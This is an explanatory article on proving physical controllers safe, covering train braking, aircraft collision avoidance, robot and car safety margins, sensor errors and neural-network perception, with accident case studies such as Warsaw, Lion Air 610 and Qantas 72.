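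In *European Train Control System* (2009), Platzer and Quesel built a basic controller from the official specification and found it unsafe because the specification lacked conditions needed for safety. For example, the radio center could replace a train's permission with one that ends directly in front of the train. The train also needs a rule for when to start braking, which takes the same form as the ground robot's. A train at 200 km/h that brakes at 0.7 m/s², accelerates at up to 0.3 m/s² and decides once a second must start braking about 2.3 km before the end of its permission.

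Platzer and Quesel derived the missing conditions and proved the completed controller safe, even with some disturbance from wind or friction. Because the written specification lacked these conditions, a manufacturer could have followed it and still built an unsafe controller. European trains were not necessarily running unsafely, since a manufacturer could have worked out the same conditions for its own software.

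American freight trains are harder to model because their air brakes take effect gradually, as the change in pressure travels down the train. In 2017, Mitsch, Gario and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens proved a controller for such trains safe on flat track. Their paper, *Formal Verification of Train Control with Air Pressure Brakes*, leaves out air and rolling resistance, which is safe because both only help a train stop. Leaving out slopes is not safe. If a train's brakes slow it at 0.3 m/s² on flat track, a 1% downhill slope reduces that by about 0.1 m/s² and increases the stopping distance by about half.

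Five years later, in *Verified Train Controllers for the Federal Railroad Administration Train Kinematics Model*, Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer verified a controller that accounts for slopes, curves, resistance and air brakes together, with funding from the Federal Railroad Administration. They write that the earlier proofs do not apply to most real scenarios, including the two above, which Platzer co-wrote, one of them with Mitsch. Platzer gives the example that renaming a bouncing ball's proof file "car" makes no car safer, because a proof is useful only if its model fits the real system.

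The 2022 team also compared its controller with an existing braking algorithm. In the simulation, a loaded freight train traveled at 60 mph through a dip in the track, and the team varied the point at which it had to stop. The existing algorithm's calculation underestimated the stopping distance for 19 of 400 such points. In practice the algorithm adds a safety offset, which hides the error but makes the train stop early. The results for one of the 19 points were:

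| Controller | Where the train stopped |
|---|---|
| Existing algorithm with its safety offset | 2,021 feet too early |
| Existing algorithm without the offset | 9 feet too late |
| Verified controller | 332 feet too early |

The railroad administration's target is for trains to stop no more than 1,000 feet early at such speeds, and only the verified controller met this target without overrunning. The proof allowed a smaller margin because it accounts for the forces that the offset covers only roughly.

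The new proof assumes that the locomotive is strong enough to hold the train on the steepest slope. In a simulation that broke this assumption, a stationary train on a 3% slope rolled downhill until its air brakes had built up enough force. The evidence is also limited to simulation. *Designing a Verified Train Protection System* (2023), a short account of the project, says that the gap between the research and what industry would find useful still needs to be closed.

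### What the proofs cost

These papers report proof steps and computing time but not working hours, so nobody can calculate from them how much work it would take to verify a new system. The effort clearly varied a great deal. Platzer and Quesel's tool proved the ETCS properties almost automatically. The proof for the surgical robot needed a handwritten script, which split the main argument into 140 cases. The complete proof has 156,024 steps, and a laptop took 70 minutes to check it.

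For ACAS X, most of the effort went into simplifying arithmetic with 18 variables, which the software could not do alone. The team first tried to prove safety with the same formulas it used to check the table, but this was much harder than expected. It then wrote each safe region in two ways, one convenient for the proof and one for the table, and proved them equivalent. The later comparison, with 16 sets of assumptions about the pilot, took about eight days on ten computers with 480 processor cores in total.

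In the slides for a 2023 talk, *Train Verification and Control Envelope Synthesis*, Kabra labels the freight-train work "Human Effort Intensive". Part of that proof used an invariant made up of 14 separate formulas. All of these figures predate the language models that can now write some proofs in under an hour, so they probably overstate the effort the logical part would take today. They are less informative about the effort of modeling, which still required someone to know that air pressure takes time to travel down a train, or that a pilot may at first do the opposite of what ACAS X advises.

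The need for expertise may have been a bigger obstacle than computing time. Platzer, who developed the logic, is an author of all of these proofs. The teams also had people who knew the machines well, including staff at Siemens, the ACAS X developers and an engineer who had helped build the surgical robot. A company without such contacts would probably have found the same work much harder.

### Keeping a proof up to date

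The teams planned for some kinds of change. The ACAS X regions do not depend on the score table, so a new table requires a new comparison but no new proof. The 2015 paper updated an earlier comparison to run 13. The freight-train proof leaves quantities such as braking force as symbols, so a railroad can substitute its own values. Mitsch, Gario and colleagues left the driver's choices open so that improved software may need no new proof. The corridor robot's model similarly leaves the robot's speed open.

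Changes to the physics took more work. Adding slopes to the train model required a new set of theorems, as did allowing later advisories in ACAS X. A small design change can also introduce an error. In the surgical robot, an improvement made after the cadaver test introduced the flaw. None of these papers covers years of updates to a product, so there is little evidence about whether companies keep such proofs current after the researchers leave.

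### Do the published cases overstate success?

The same small research community chose the systems to verify, built the tools and reported the results. Any attempts that failed because the model was too complicated or the company lost interest may never have been published, so we can't infer from the published cases how often verification succeeds. "Formal Verification of ACAS X" reports 15 billion counterexamples, which a reader might not expect from the title. None of these papers reports a machine in regular service whose complete controller has been proved safe.

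The evidence that verification finds errors is stronger. Verification exposed missing conditions in a railway specification, a dangerous correction in a surgical robot and bad advice in an aircraft warning system. The papers also state their assumptions, so later authors could see that the train proofs had left out slopes.

Jeannin and colleagues observe that industrial systems are "rarely designed for verification, but rather for operational needs". The surgical robot's algorithm was small and its developers were willing to change it, so the team could redesign it until the proof succeeded. The ACAS X team, however, had to take the score table as it was. They could prove which advice would be safe and count the points where the table's advice differed, but correcting the table was up to the developers.

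## What must be assumed about the physical world?

Every proof about a hybrid controller depends on physical assumptions. The first train proofs, for example, assumed a flat track. Apart from those about sensors, these assumptions fall into six groups, and each group needs its own evidence.

| Assumption | Example | How engineers justify it | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations of motion | Only the engine and brakes change a train's speed | Known physics, test runs, leaving out only forces that help | The machine moves in ways the proof does not cover |
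| Actuator strength and delay | The brakes deliver at least 2 m/s² | Specifications, brake tests, limits on wear | The machine needs more room than the controller leaves |
| Control timing | The controller decides at least every 0.1 s | Timing analysis and measurements on the actual computer | The machine travels too far on an old command |
| Starting conditions | The robot starts at rest, touching nothing | A check before the controller takes over | The controller may begin in a situation that no command can save |
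| People and other machines | Nobody approaches faster than 1.4 m/s | Observed behavior, traffic law, fences | A collision can happen although the controller followed its rule |
| Operating domain | The floor is dry and level | Maps, weather data, restricted areas | Several of the other assumptions may fail at once |

Starting conditions matter most when control passes from one controller to another. The ground-robot theorems of Mitsch and colleagues assume that the robot starts at rest, but they also hold for a moving robot that has more than its braking distance in front of it. If a person steers the robot and then switches to the verified controller, something has to check at that moment that the robot has enough room to brake.

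The groups also interact. As Koopman, Osyk and Weast point out in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), a tire has limited grip, and any grip it uses for turning is not available for braking. If the tires can deliver 0.8 g in total and a curve takes 0.5 g, only about 0.62 g remains for braking. The ground-robot proofs use one minimum braking rate b for both straight and curved paths, so b has to be the rate the robot can still reach in its tightest turn.

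### A robot with half its braking

When the ground robot travels at 1.5 m/s and a person walks toward it at 1.4 m/s, the robot needs a margin of about 2.06 m for passive safety if it brakes at 2 m/s². If the brakes deliver only 1 m/s², the required margin grows to about 3.82 m. The robot's braking distance doubles from 0.56 to 1.13 m, the distance the person covers during braking doubles from 1.05 to 2.10 m, and the allowance for reaction time grows from 0.44 to 0.59 m.

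Suppose nobody updates the controller for weak brakes. At a gap of 2.06 m, it still lets the robot accelerate for one 0.1 s cycle. The robot then starts braking at 1.6 m/s, with a gap of 1.77 m. With good brakes, it would stop after 0.8 s, just before the person reached it. With weak brakes, it needs 1.6 s to stop, but it collides with the person after 0.66 s, while still moving at about 0.94 m/s.

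The theorem is still true, because it only covers robots that brake at b or better. It can also cover the weak brakes, because b is a symbol that an engineer can set to 1 without a new proof. But someone has to notice that the brakes have changed. Mitsch and colleagues suggest setting b either to the minimum in the brakes' specification or to the braking that the current terrain allows. The second choice gives a smaller margin on good floors but requires a reliable estimate of the braking the floor allows. For cars, Koopman and colleagues list overheated or wet brakes, worn parts and badly inflated tires as reasons braking may fall short, and suggest that a car could occasionally test its brakes while driving.

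### Proofs that hold for the wrong reason

Some proofs succeed because their assumptions contradict each other, so that no possible world satisfies them. Suppose a robot's cycles last between 180 and 220 milliseconds, but the model uses seconds, and an engineer enters the minimum as 180 and the maximum as 0.22. No cycle can meet both limits, so the model has no runs in which the robot moves, and the prover will confirm that even a robot without brakes never hits the wall.

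An engineer can catch this mistake by also proving that at least one complete cycle is possible. The engineer can also try to prove something absurd, such as that the robot never moves. If that proof succeeds, the model is broken.

These checks miss subtler errors. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples from automated driving. In both, a car has to stop for an obstacle, and the model assumes the obstacle is never closer than the car's braking distance. This sounds reasonable, since no controller can avoid an obstacle that appears directly in front of a moving car, but the model applies the assumption again in every cycle.

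In the first example, the car is at rest 1 m from the obstacle, each control cycle lasts 1 second, and the car can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brake at 3 m/s². The faulty controller checks only that the car will not reach the obstacle within the next cycle. It rules out full acceleration, which would cover exactly 1 m, but allows 1.8 m/s², which covers 0.9 m. One second later the car is 0.1 m from the obstacle and moving at 1.8 m/s, so it needs 0.54 m to stop.

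A real car with this faulty controller would crash. In the model, however, an obstacle only 0.1 m away now violates the assumption, so the logic discards every run in which the obstacle stays where it was. KeYmaera X therefore proves the controller safe, because the obstacle has jumped out of the way in all the remaining runs.

To prevent this, Selvaraj and colleagues require that the model still allow the obstacle to stay put in every state that satisfies the invariant. The invariant in the faulty proof, that the car has not passed the obstacle, is too weak to meet this condition. A stronger invariant, that the obstacle is at least a braking distance away, meets it. With this invariant, the faulty controller can no longer be proved safe, but a controller that also leaves room to brake after accelerating can. If the obstacle were 1 m away, that controller would not let the car start, because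 it requires 1.67 m.

In the second example, a main controller drives the car and a safety controller can override it. The engineer assumes so much about the main controller that it could never cause a crash by itself, so the proof would succeed with any safety controller, even a useless one. The engineer can check for this problem by deleting the safety controller from the model and trying the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the original proof didn't show that the safety controller works.

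### An aircraft that may maneuver

Assumptions about other people are the hardest to justify, because people have their own plans. The ACAS X proofs described earlier rely on the intruder flying straight. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) drops this assumption by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots. It uses differential game logic, an extension of dL in which two players make separate choices. A proof shows that one player has a winning strategy, a way of choosing that works whatever the other player does.

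In the version with vertical maneuvers, the pilot first chooses a vertical acceleration. The intruder may then change its own acceleration, within a limit c, any number of times before the pilot can respond. This order is deliberately unfair to the pilot because ACAS X tracks the intruder's position and speed but not its acceleration.

The pilot's winning strategy is to accelerate at a + c in the direction of the advisory. Here a is the minimum acceleration that the FAA assumes of a pilot, which is a quarter of gravity for most advisories. Whatever the intruder does, the aircraft's relative vertical speed then changes at a rate of at least a, just as if the intruder were flying straight. Once that relative speed reaches its target, the pilot keeps accelerating at c to cancel anything the intruder might do, so the earlier formula for the safe region still works.

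The strategy requires an aircraft that can accelerate at a + c. If a and the intruder's acceleration c are both a quarter of gravity, the pilot's aircraft must be able to accelerate at half of gravity. Cleaveland and colleagues accept this condition because no strategy can guarantee escape from a more maneuverable intruder. They suggest estimating c from the intruder's aircraft type. But even a moderate value becomes unrealistic in a long encounter. Accelerating at a quarter of gravity for 20 seconds adds about 9,700 feet per minute to the climb rate, almost four times the rate that the strongest advisory requires.

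The new theorem covers more intruders than the earlier one, but its guarantee is weaker. The earlier theorem proved safety for every way of obeying the advisory. The new one proves only that a safe maneuver exists, and the pilot may have to do more than accelerate at *a* to perform it.

### Reasonable behavior on the road

Cars can't use the same approach, because they constantly pass close enough to other cars to be hit. A car with traffic on all sides has no strategy that avoids a collision whatever the other drivers do. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, observe that a car could avoid such situations only by staying in the parking lot. They propose Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) instead, which is meant to ensure that the car never causes an accident, though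 others may still cause one.

RSS turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas for five rules. A car must not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly. It must not insist on its right of way, must be careful where visibility is limited, and must avoid any accident that it can avoid without causing another. For the first rule, the minimum distance to the car in front is

d = v_r ρ + ½Aρ² + (v_r + Aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

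or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front car, ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time, and A is the highest acceleration it may use during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes at b_max at most.

The first three terms have the same form as the ground robot's margin. The last subtracts the front car's stopping distance, assuming that its driver brakes no harder than b_max. The car's brakes may be able to exceed b_max, but the rule treats harder braking as unreasonable. If the driver brakes harder anyway, the proof no longer applies. By contrast, c in the ACAS X game is a limit on what the intruder can physically do.

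When the distance becomes too small, the rear car must brake within ρ seconds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, as long as the front car brakes no harder than b_max and doesn't roll backward. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formally verified theorems for cars traveling in the same direction or toward each other. If all drivers followed the RSS rules and the rules' assumptions held, there would be no accidents. But *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies the rules from the perspective of a single car, because that car's developers do not control the others.

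### The price of caution

A higher b_max protects against more drivers but requires longer gaps. Koopman and colleagues calculated the distance for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 s and an acceleration of up to 0.3 g during it. The last column below converts their distances into traffic, for cars 5 m long:

| Front car brakes at most at | Rear car brakes at least at | Distance | Cars per lane per hour |
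|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 g | 0.6 g | 40.5 m | 1,980 |
| No limit | 0.6 g | 72.4 m | 1,160 |
| 1.0 g | 0.05 g (ice) | 695.3 m | 130 |

With no limit on b_max, the rule treats every car in front as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values because the choice determines what drivers may assume about each other. *ScenePilot* (2026) describes RSS as widely adopted and its distances as intentionally conservative.

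The main criticism is that the formula needs values the car does not have. Grip can differ between two tire tracks in the same lane, and a front car on cleared road can stop much faster than a rear car on ice beside it. Koopman and colleagues argue that assuming the worst everywhere makes the car unusable, while picking a bound that is only usually true "simply buries the problem". They also found that the original formula can miss a collision during braking. If the rear car brakes at 0.6 g and the front car at 0.3 g, the formula requires no gap at 25 m/s, because the rear car would stop first. But the rear car would hit the front car before stopping, and needs a gap of 2.2 m to avoid this. The original derivation assumes that the front car brakes harder, so the proof was sound but did not cover this case.

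They address the main problem by dividing the operating domain into many small ones, such as "dry, flat highway" and "hill with possible ice", each with its own bounds and proof. The car's software estimates which domain it is in and uses that domain's distance. It can also switch early, such as before a bridge in near-freezing weather. One of the three worked at Intel, Mobileye's owner, which also funded the research, so the developers are partly answering their own critics.

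This is a sensible answer, because cars don't have to leave 695 m gaps on dry roads. But it moves the uncertainty into the choice of domain. If the software picks "dry" on an icy road, the car leaves 40.5 m where it needs 695.3 m, and the proof for dry roads does not apply. Koopman and colleagues left the mathematics of choosing a domain to future work.

*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) argues that RSS can assign responsibility in problematic ways when a car departs from the prescribed response and the departure turns out to help other road users. The objection matters for deciding fault, but it does not affect the proof about following distance.

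### The landing in Warsaw

On September 14, 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt, ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw. Two of the 70 people on board died. The accident shows the harm a wrong physical assumption can do in a real controller, although nobody had presented the aircraft's braking logic as a proved hybrid controller.

An aircraft must not deploy its ground spoilers (panels on the wings that destroy lift) or reverse its engines' thrust while it is still flying. The A320's software therefore had to determine whether the aircraft was on the ground. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions:

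- Ground spoilers: both main landing gear legs are compressed, which takes a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or the wheels on both sides are turning faster than 72 knots.
- Thrust reversers: both main legs are compressed.

The logic thus assumed that soon after landing, an aircraft rests on both legs or spins its wheels on both sides. At Warsaw this took nine seconds. The crew had been warned of wind shear, a sudden change in wind, and were flying about 20 knots faster than normal, with a strong tailwind. They had banked the aircraft to the right against the crosswind they expected, and the right gear touched down first, 770 m past the start of the runway. At that speed the wings still carried much of the aircraft's weight, and the left leg did not compress until the aircraft was 1,525 m along the 2,800 m runway.

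The spoilers and reversers then began to work. The wheel brakes, which had a separate condition based on wheel speed, began working about four seconds later. Water on the runway reduced the tires' grip, probably from the start. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 m beyond it.

The aircraft's average deceleration, calculated from the recorded speeds, was about 2 m/s² between the left gear's touchdown and the end of the runway. If it had slowed at that rate from the first touchdown, it would have stopped close to the runway's end. The delay therefore mattered a great deal, but so did the speed, the tailwind and the long landing. The Main Commission also criticized the crew for not checking whether the runway was long enough at their speed, and for trying to brake instead of aborting the landing.

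The software followed its rules throughout. Even a correct proof that the spoilers never deploy in flight would not have prevented this accident, which happened because they deployed too late on the ground. Ruling that out requires proving a second property, that the spoilers deploy within a time limit after touchdown, and that proof needs an assumption about how an aircraft lands in a tailwind on a wet runway.

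### Models learned from data

So far, a person has written down the equations. This is difficult for some machines, such as a robot hand pressing on a soft object or a drone flying close to the ground, so engineers can fit a model to recorded motion instead. One common design keeps the known physics f and trains a model g to predict what f misses:

x′ = f(x, u) + g(x, u) + w, with |w| ≤ W

Here x is the state, u is the command and w is the model's remaining error. A proof needs a limit W on the size of w that holds for every state and command in the operating domain. A low average error on test data is not enough, because the model can still be badly wrong in a few states, and the machine may be in one of them when an error is most dangerous.

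With a valid W, the rest of the proof can proceed as before. Suppose a learned model predicts that the ground robot brakes at 2 m/s², with an error of at most 0.3 m/s². The engineer then sets the braking rate b to 1.7 m/s², which increases the margin for the walking person from 2.06 to 2.37 m.

To obtain W, engineers can assume a limit on how quickly the error changes between tests. If they test the robot's braking at speeds 0.5 m/s apart, every speed in the tested range is within 0.25 m/s of a test. Suppose the largest error they measure is 0.2 m/s², and they assume the error changes by at most 0.4 m/s² for each 1 m/s of speed. Then W = 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.3 m/s². The tests can show that 0.4 is too low, but not that it is high enough. The number of tests also grows quickly with the number of quantities, and testing every combination of six quantities with ten values each requires a million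 tests.

A Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a standard deviation to each prediction, can require less data. The standard deviation is small near the data and larger elsewhere. If the measurement noise is well behaved and the true function is as smooth as the engineer assumed, then with a chosen probability, such as 99%, the true value is within a fixed multiple of the standard deviation of the prediction everywhere in the domain. The engineer chooses this multiple based on the assumed smoothness. A wheel that rolls from carpet onto tile can violate the smoothness assumption because the friction jumps.

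*Conformal prediction* needs no assumption about smoothness. The engineer records the model's largest error in each of 99 runs it was not trained on and takes the 95th smallest. The error in the next run will not exceed this value with at least 95% probability, provided that run comes from the same conditions as the others. For 99.9%, the engineer needs at least 999 runs. The probability covers the whole run rather than each decision, which is important for a robot that makes ten decisions a second.

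The requirement of identical conditions is easy to violate. A controller that uses the new model may drive differently from the one that collected the data, and so reach states that the data barely covers. Similarly, if all 99 runs took place on a dry floor, the 95% no longer applies when the floor is wet.

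## How far can a guarantee rest on sensors?

The ground robot's margin of 2.06 m assumes that the robot knows its exact position and speed, which no sensor can provide. Mitsch and colleagues prove that if the error in the position estimate has a known limit Δp, the robot is still passively safe when it adds Δp to its margin. For an error of up to 0.3 m, the margin becomes 2.36 m. Whenever the robot measures that much room, it actually has at least 2.06 m.

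Speed errors also increase the margin. If the speed reading may be up to 0.1 m/s too low, a robot that reads 1.5 m/s has to calculate its margin for 1.6 m/s, which adds another 0.16 m.

Engineers take these limits from the sensor's specification or from measurements, and the limits have to hold every time. If a limit holds only with some probability, the theorem gives only a probability of safety.

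### Obstacles that the sensors miss

Suppose a person stands 2 m in front of a robot, and the wall behind the person is 10 m from the robot. If the sensors miss the person, the robot measures 10 m, an error of 8 m. A margin of 10.06 m would cover this case, but not if the wall were 20 m away. The error depends on how far away the object behind the person is, so no fixed margin is large enough.

Glass often causes this problem. In *Self-Supervised Online Learning for Safety-Critical Control using Stereo Vision* (2022), a four-legged robot with a stereo camera walked toward various obstacles, and a barrier function was meant to stop it in time. The version that used the camera's raw measurements failed in every setting, including one with glass. A version that learned the camera's errors as the robot walked stopped it in the right place in every setting except the one with glass, where the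 version's uncertainty was so high that the robot walked away.

Mitsch and colleagues also prove a theorem for robots with a limited field of view. The robot must always be able to stop within the area it could see when it chose its path. But the formula allows any collision with an obstacle that was not visible at that moment. It treats a person who steps out of a doorway the same as a person in plain view whom the sensors missed, so the theorem remains true even if the robot drives into either one.

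### Checking readings against the model

A sensor may also drift or break. A *runtime monitor*, a check that runs while the machine operates, can catch some of these faults by comparing successive readings with the model. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) shows what such a check proves, assuming that the sensor is never off by more than Δ. The monitor raises an alarm if, according to the model, no true value within Δ of the last reading could have led to a true value within Δ of the new reading.

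In their example, an aircraft measures the speed of another aircraft flying at constant speed, with an error of at most Δ = 0.1. Two readings of the same speed can therefore differ by as much as 0.2, so the monitor has to allow changes of that size between consecutive readings. If the readings are 0.50, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.74, each change is only 0.08 and the monitor raises no alarm, even though the first and last readings differ by 0.24, which is too much for any constant speed to fit all four.

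A second version of the monitor catches this drift by tracking which true speeds fit all the readings so far. The first reading gives a range of 0.40 to 0.60. The second narrows it to 0.48 to 0.60, and the third to 0.56 to 0.60. The fourth fits only speeds of at least 0.64, so no speed fits all four readings and the monitor raises an alarm.

Mitsch and Platzer prove that the invariant holds for the true state, which the controller never sees, under three conditions. The controller must choose commands that are safe for every true value in the range, the sensor's error must stay within Δ, and the monitor must not have raised an alarm. They leave it to other software to detect faulty sensors and correct outliers. This matters because a sensor that always reads 0.5 too high passes both versions of the check, because its readings fit an aircraft that is flying faster.

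### Barrier functions that allow for error

A barrier function has the same problem, because the filter has to use the estimated state x̂ instead of the true state x. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tighten the usual inequality to

h′(x̂, u) − ε(K₁ + K₂‖u‖) ≥ −γh(x̂)

Here ε is the largest possible error in the estimate, and K₁ and K₂ depend on how quickly the terms of the original inequality change with the state. The allowance grows with the size of the command u because the effect of a command can depend on the true state, and the filter has only an estimate of it.

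If only the ground robot's distance is uncertain, this amounts to subtracting ε from h. At 1.5 m/s and a measured distance of 0.80 m, an ε of 0.1 m lowers the upper limit on acceleration from 1.17 to −0.17 m/s², so the robot has to brake at least gently.

The theorem guarantees that the true state never leaves the safe region, as long as ε is a valid limit and some command always satisfies the stricter inequality. If ε is too large, there may be no such command. Engineers therefore often let the filter violate the inequality at a penalty, so that it always produces a command. Dean and colleagues acknowledge that this relaxed filter does not necessarily keep the machine safe.

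They tested the method on a simulated Segway that must not tilt too far. With an offset of 0.2 in the measured tilt, the standard filter let the Segway leave the safe region and the robust one did not. The result was the same when a model trained on 800 camera images estimated the position and tilt. In that test, the largest error with the robust filter was 0.201, slightly more than the 0.2 it assumed, so the theorem did not strictly cover the run. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) later tried the approach on a real Segway with a stereo camera.

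The allowance is hard to choose when the error changes over time. In *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025), a robot drove on a raised platform it could fall off. A filter with no allowance failed, and so did one robust design. A design with fixed allowances braked early and strayed from its path. The best design recalculated its allowances every 20 ms control cycle. But it took its error limit from the software that estimated the robot's position, so the limit would be too small if that software underestimated its own error.

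### Adding more sensors

None of these theorems helps with a missed obstacle, because the sensor's error then exceeds any useful limit. The usual remedy is to add a second sensor of a different kind, such as a laser scanner next to a camera. If each sensor misses an obstacle once in 1,000 cases and the misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in a million cases.

Suppose that 5% of each sensor's misses have a cause that affects both sensors, such as fog or a shared power supply. These shared causes alone make both sensors miss in 0.05 × 1/1,000 of cases, or once in 20,000. The joint miss rate is then about 50 times what it would be if the sensors failed independently.

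Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. A third sensor barely helps if the same causes affect it too. If the three sensors failed independently, they would all miss in one case in a billion, but the true rate is still about one in 20,000. Engineers can't discover the 5% of misses they share by testing each sensor separately, so they have to test the sensors together, in enough cases to see joint failures.

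Errors in successive images are also correlated. A robot that decides ten times a second gets nearly identical images from one decision to the next, so a network that misses a person in one image will probably miss the same person in the next. A robot that stops whenever either of two sensors reports an obstacle also stops for the false alarms of both.

### Lion Air 610 and Qantas 72

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The final report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) examines a function called MCAS, which pushes the nose down when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. MCAS took this angle from a single sensor, which a repair shop had miscalibrated so that it read about 21 degrees too high. The aircraft had a second, working sensor, but MCAS did not compare the two.

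A faulty angle reading also triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, and 157 people died. Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and switches MCAS off if they disagree. It can't do more than that with two sensors, because comparing them doesn't show which one is wrong.

A system with three sensors can outvote a faulty one, but its voting rule can be wrong. On October 7, 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, twice pitched its nose down over the Indian Ocean without a command from the pilots. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew were hurt. In its final report (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the dives to one of the three units that supply air data, which had begun to send brief false spikes.

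The flight computers compared all three units. After a spike, they held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. This worked unless the same unit was sending another spike when the 1.2 seconds ran out. The computers then used the false value, even though the other two units were right throughout.

This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. A rule with a timer is easy to describe as a hybrid system, so an attempted proof might have exposed the flaw much earlier, but only if someone had included repeated spikes among the possible faults.

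### A network that reads camera images

In both accidents, engineers could at least define a correct reading. Finding a pedestrian in a camera image is harder because no formula defines which images contain one, so engineers train a network on labeled examples instead. A safety filter that gets its obstacle positions from such a network can therefore fail even if its barrier function is correct.

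Researchers often study an easier task, in which the right answer is a number. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network for steering an aircraft on the ground. TaxiNet uses an image from an onboard camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centerline and the angle at which it is pointing. A conventional controller then uses these estimates to steer.

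In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) worked with Boeing to test TaxiNet, a neural network that estimates an aircraft's position on the runway. They ran about 4,000 simulations at random times of day and in random weather. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 m of the centerline in ten seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. It succeeded in 55.2% of the runs and left the runway in 9.1%. When the team gave the controller the true position instead of TaxiNet's estimate, the aircraft passed every test it had failed, so the network was responsible for all the failures.

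TaxiNet did badly in dim morning light, at a crossing with another runway, and on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's shadow moved across the image. The team switched off shadows in the simulator and confirmed that they had caused the afternoon failures. After retraining on more varied images, the best version succeeded in 83% of runs and left the runway in 0.6%, but it still could not handle the crossing.

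Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, measured the effect of light. TaxiNet estimated the aircraft's heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. The team combined these error rates with a simplified model of the aircraft, which has at least a 90% chance of starting on the centerline and pointing straight ahead. They then calculated the worst-case probability that it strays too far over two periods of 20 steps:

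| Lighting in the two periods | Probability of straying too far |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Calculated from bright and dark images pooled together | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. Even the separate figures rest on the assumption that the network's random errors are independent from one step to the next. A shadow that misleads the network for several seconds could do more harm than this calculation shows.

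### Proofs with an artificial camera

A proof must cover every image the camera might produce, but nobody can write down that set. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the camera with a neural network that generates a runway image for any given position and heading. Two more inputs vary details such as the markings. Combining this network with the steering network gives a single network with four inputs, which existing tools can analyze.

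The team divided all positions and headings into 16,384 cells and calculated which cells the aircraft could reach from each one. From this, they proved that an aircraft anywhere on the runway, pointing within 10 degrees of straight ahead, reaches a region near the center within 16 seconds and stays there.

This result holds only for images that the generator can produce. The generator learned from 10,000 simulated images of 8 by 16 pixels, all from the same 200 m of runway. Katz and colleagues left to future work other weather and times of day, which caused TaxiNet to make errors in Boeing's tests. Noise can also invalidate the result. *SAVER* (2024) added random noise to every pixel and found that an aircraft starting 5 m off the centerline could not get within 1 m of it with 90% likelihood over the next 100 m.

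The newest generators are more realistic. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, trained one whose extra inputs are physical conditions such as lighting, so an engineer can state which conditions a proof covers. They also improved the analysis itself and applied it to a simulated car that has to brake for a stationary obstacle. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells:

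| Images | Generator | Proved safe | Unsafe start found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale | Older design | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Color | New design | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The best earlier method had left 3,868 of the grayscale cells undecided. But the complete result uses the older generator, whose images scored only 0.449 for similarity to the simulator's, where 1 means identical. The new color generator's images scored 0.823. Akinwande and colleagues say that no formal guarantee connects either kind of image to a real camera.

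The most accurate of three networks was also harder to verify than a simpler one. Its distance estimates were off by an average of 0.17 m, compared with 0.38 m for the simpler network. In about ten hours of computing, the team could verify only 10 cells for the more accurate network and 120 for the simpler one.

### Perception contracts

Another approach separates the part that engineers can prove from the part they have to test. A *perception contract*, as *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines it, assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of acceptable estimates. It has to satisfy two conditions:

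- Under a stated range of conditions, the network's estimate is always in M(x).
- If the controller receives any estimate in M(x), the machine stays within its invariant.

For the ground robot, M could contain every distance within 0.3 m of the true one. The second condition then follows from the theorem of Mitsch and colleagues. The first depends on both the network and the world, and the evidence for it usually comes from tests. If the network misses a pedestrian, the first condition is false, and proving the second does not guarantee safety.

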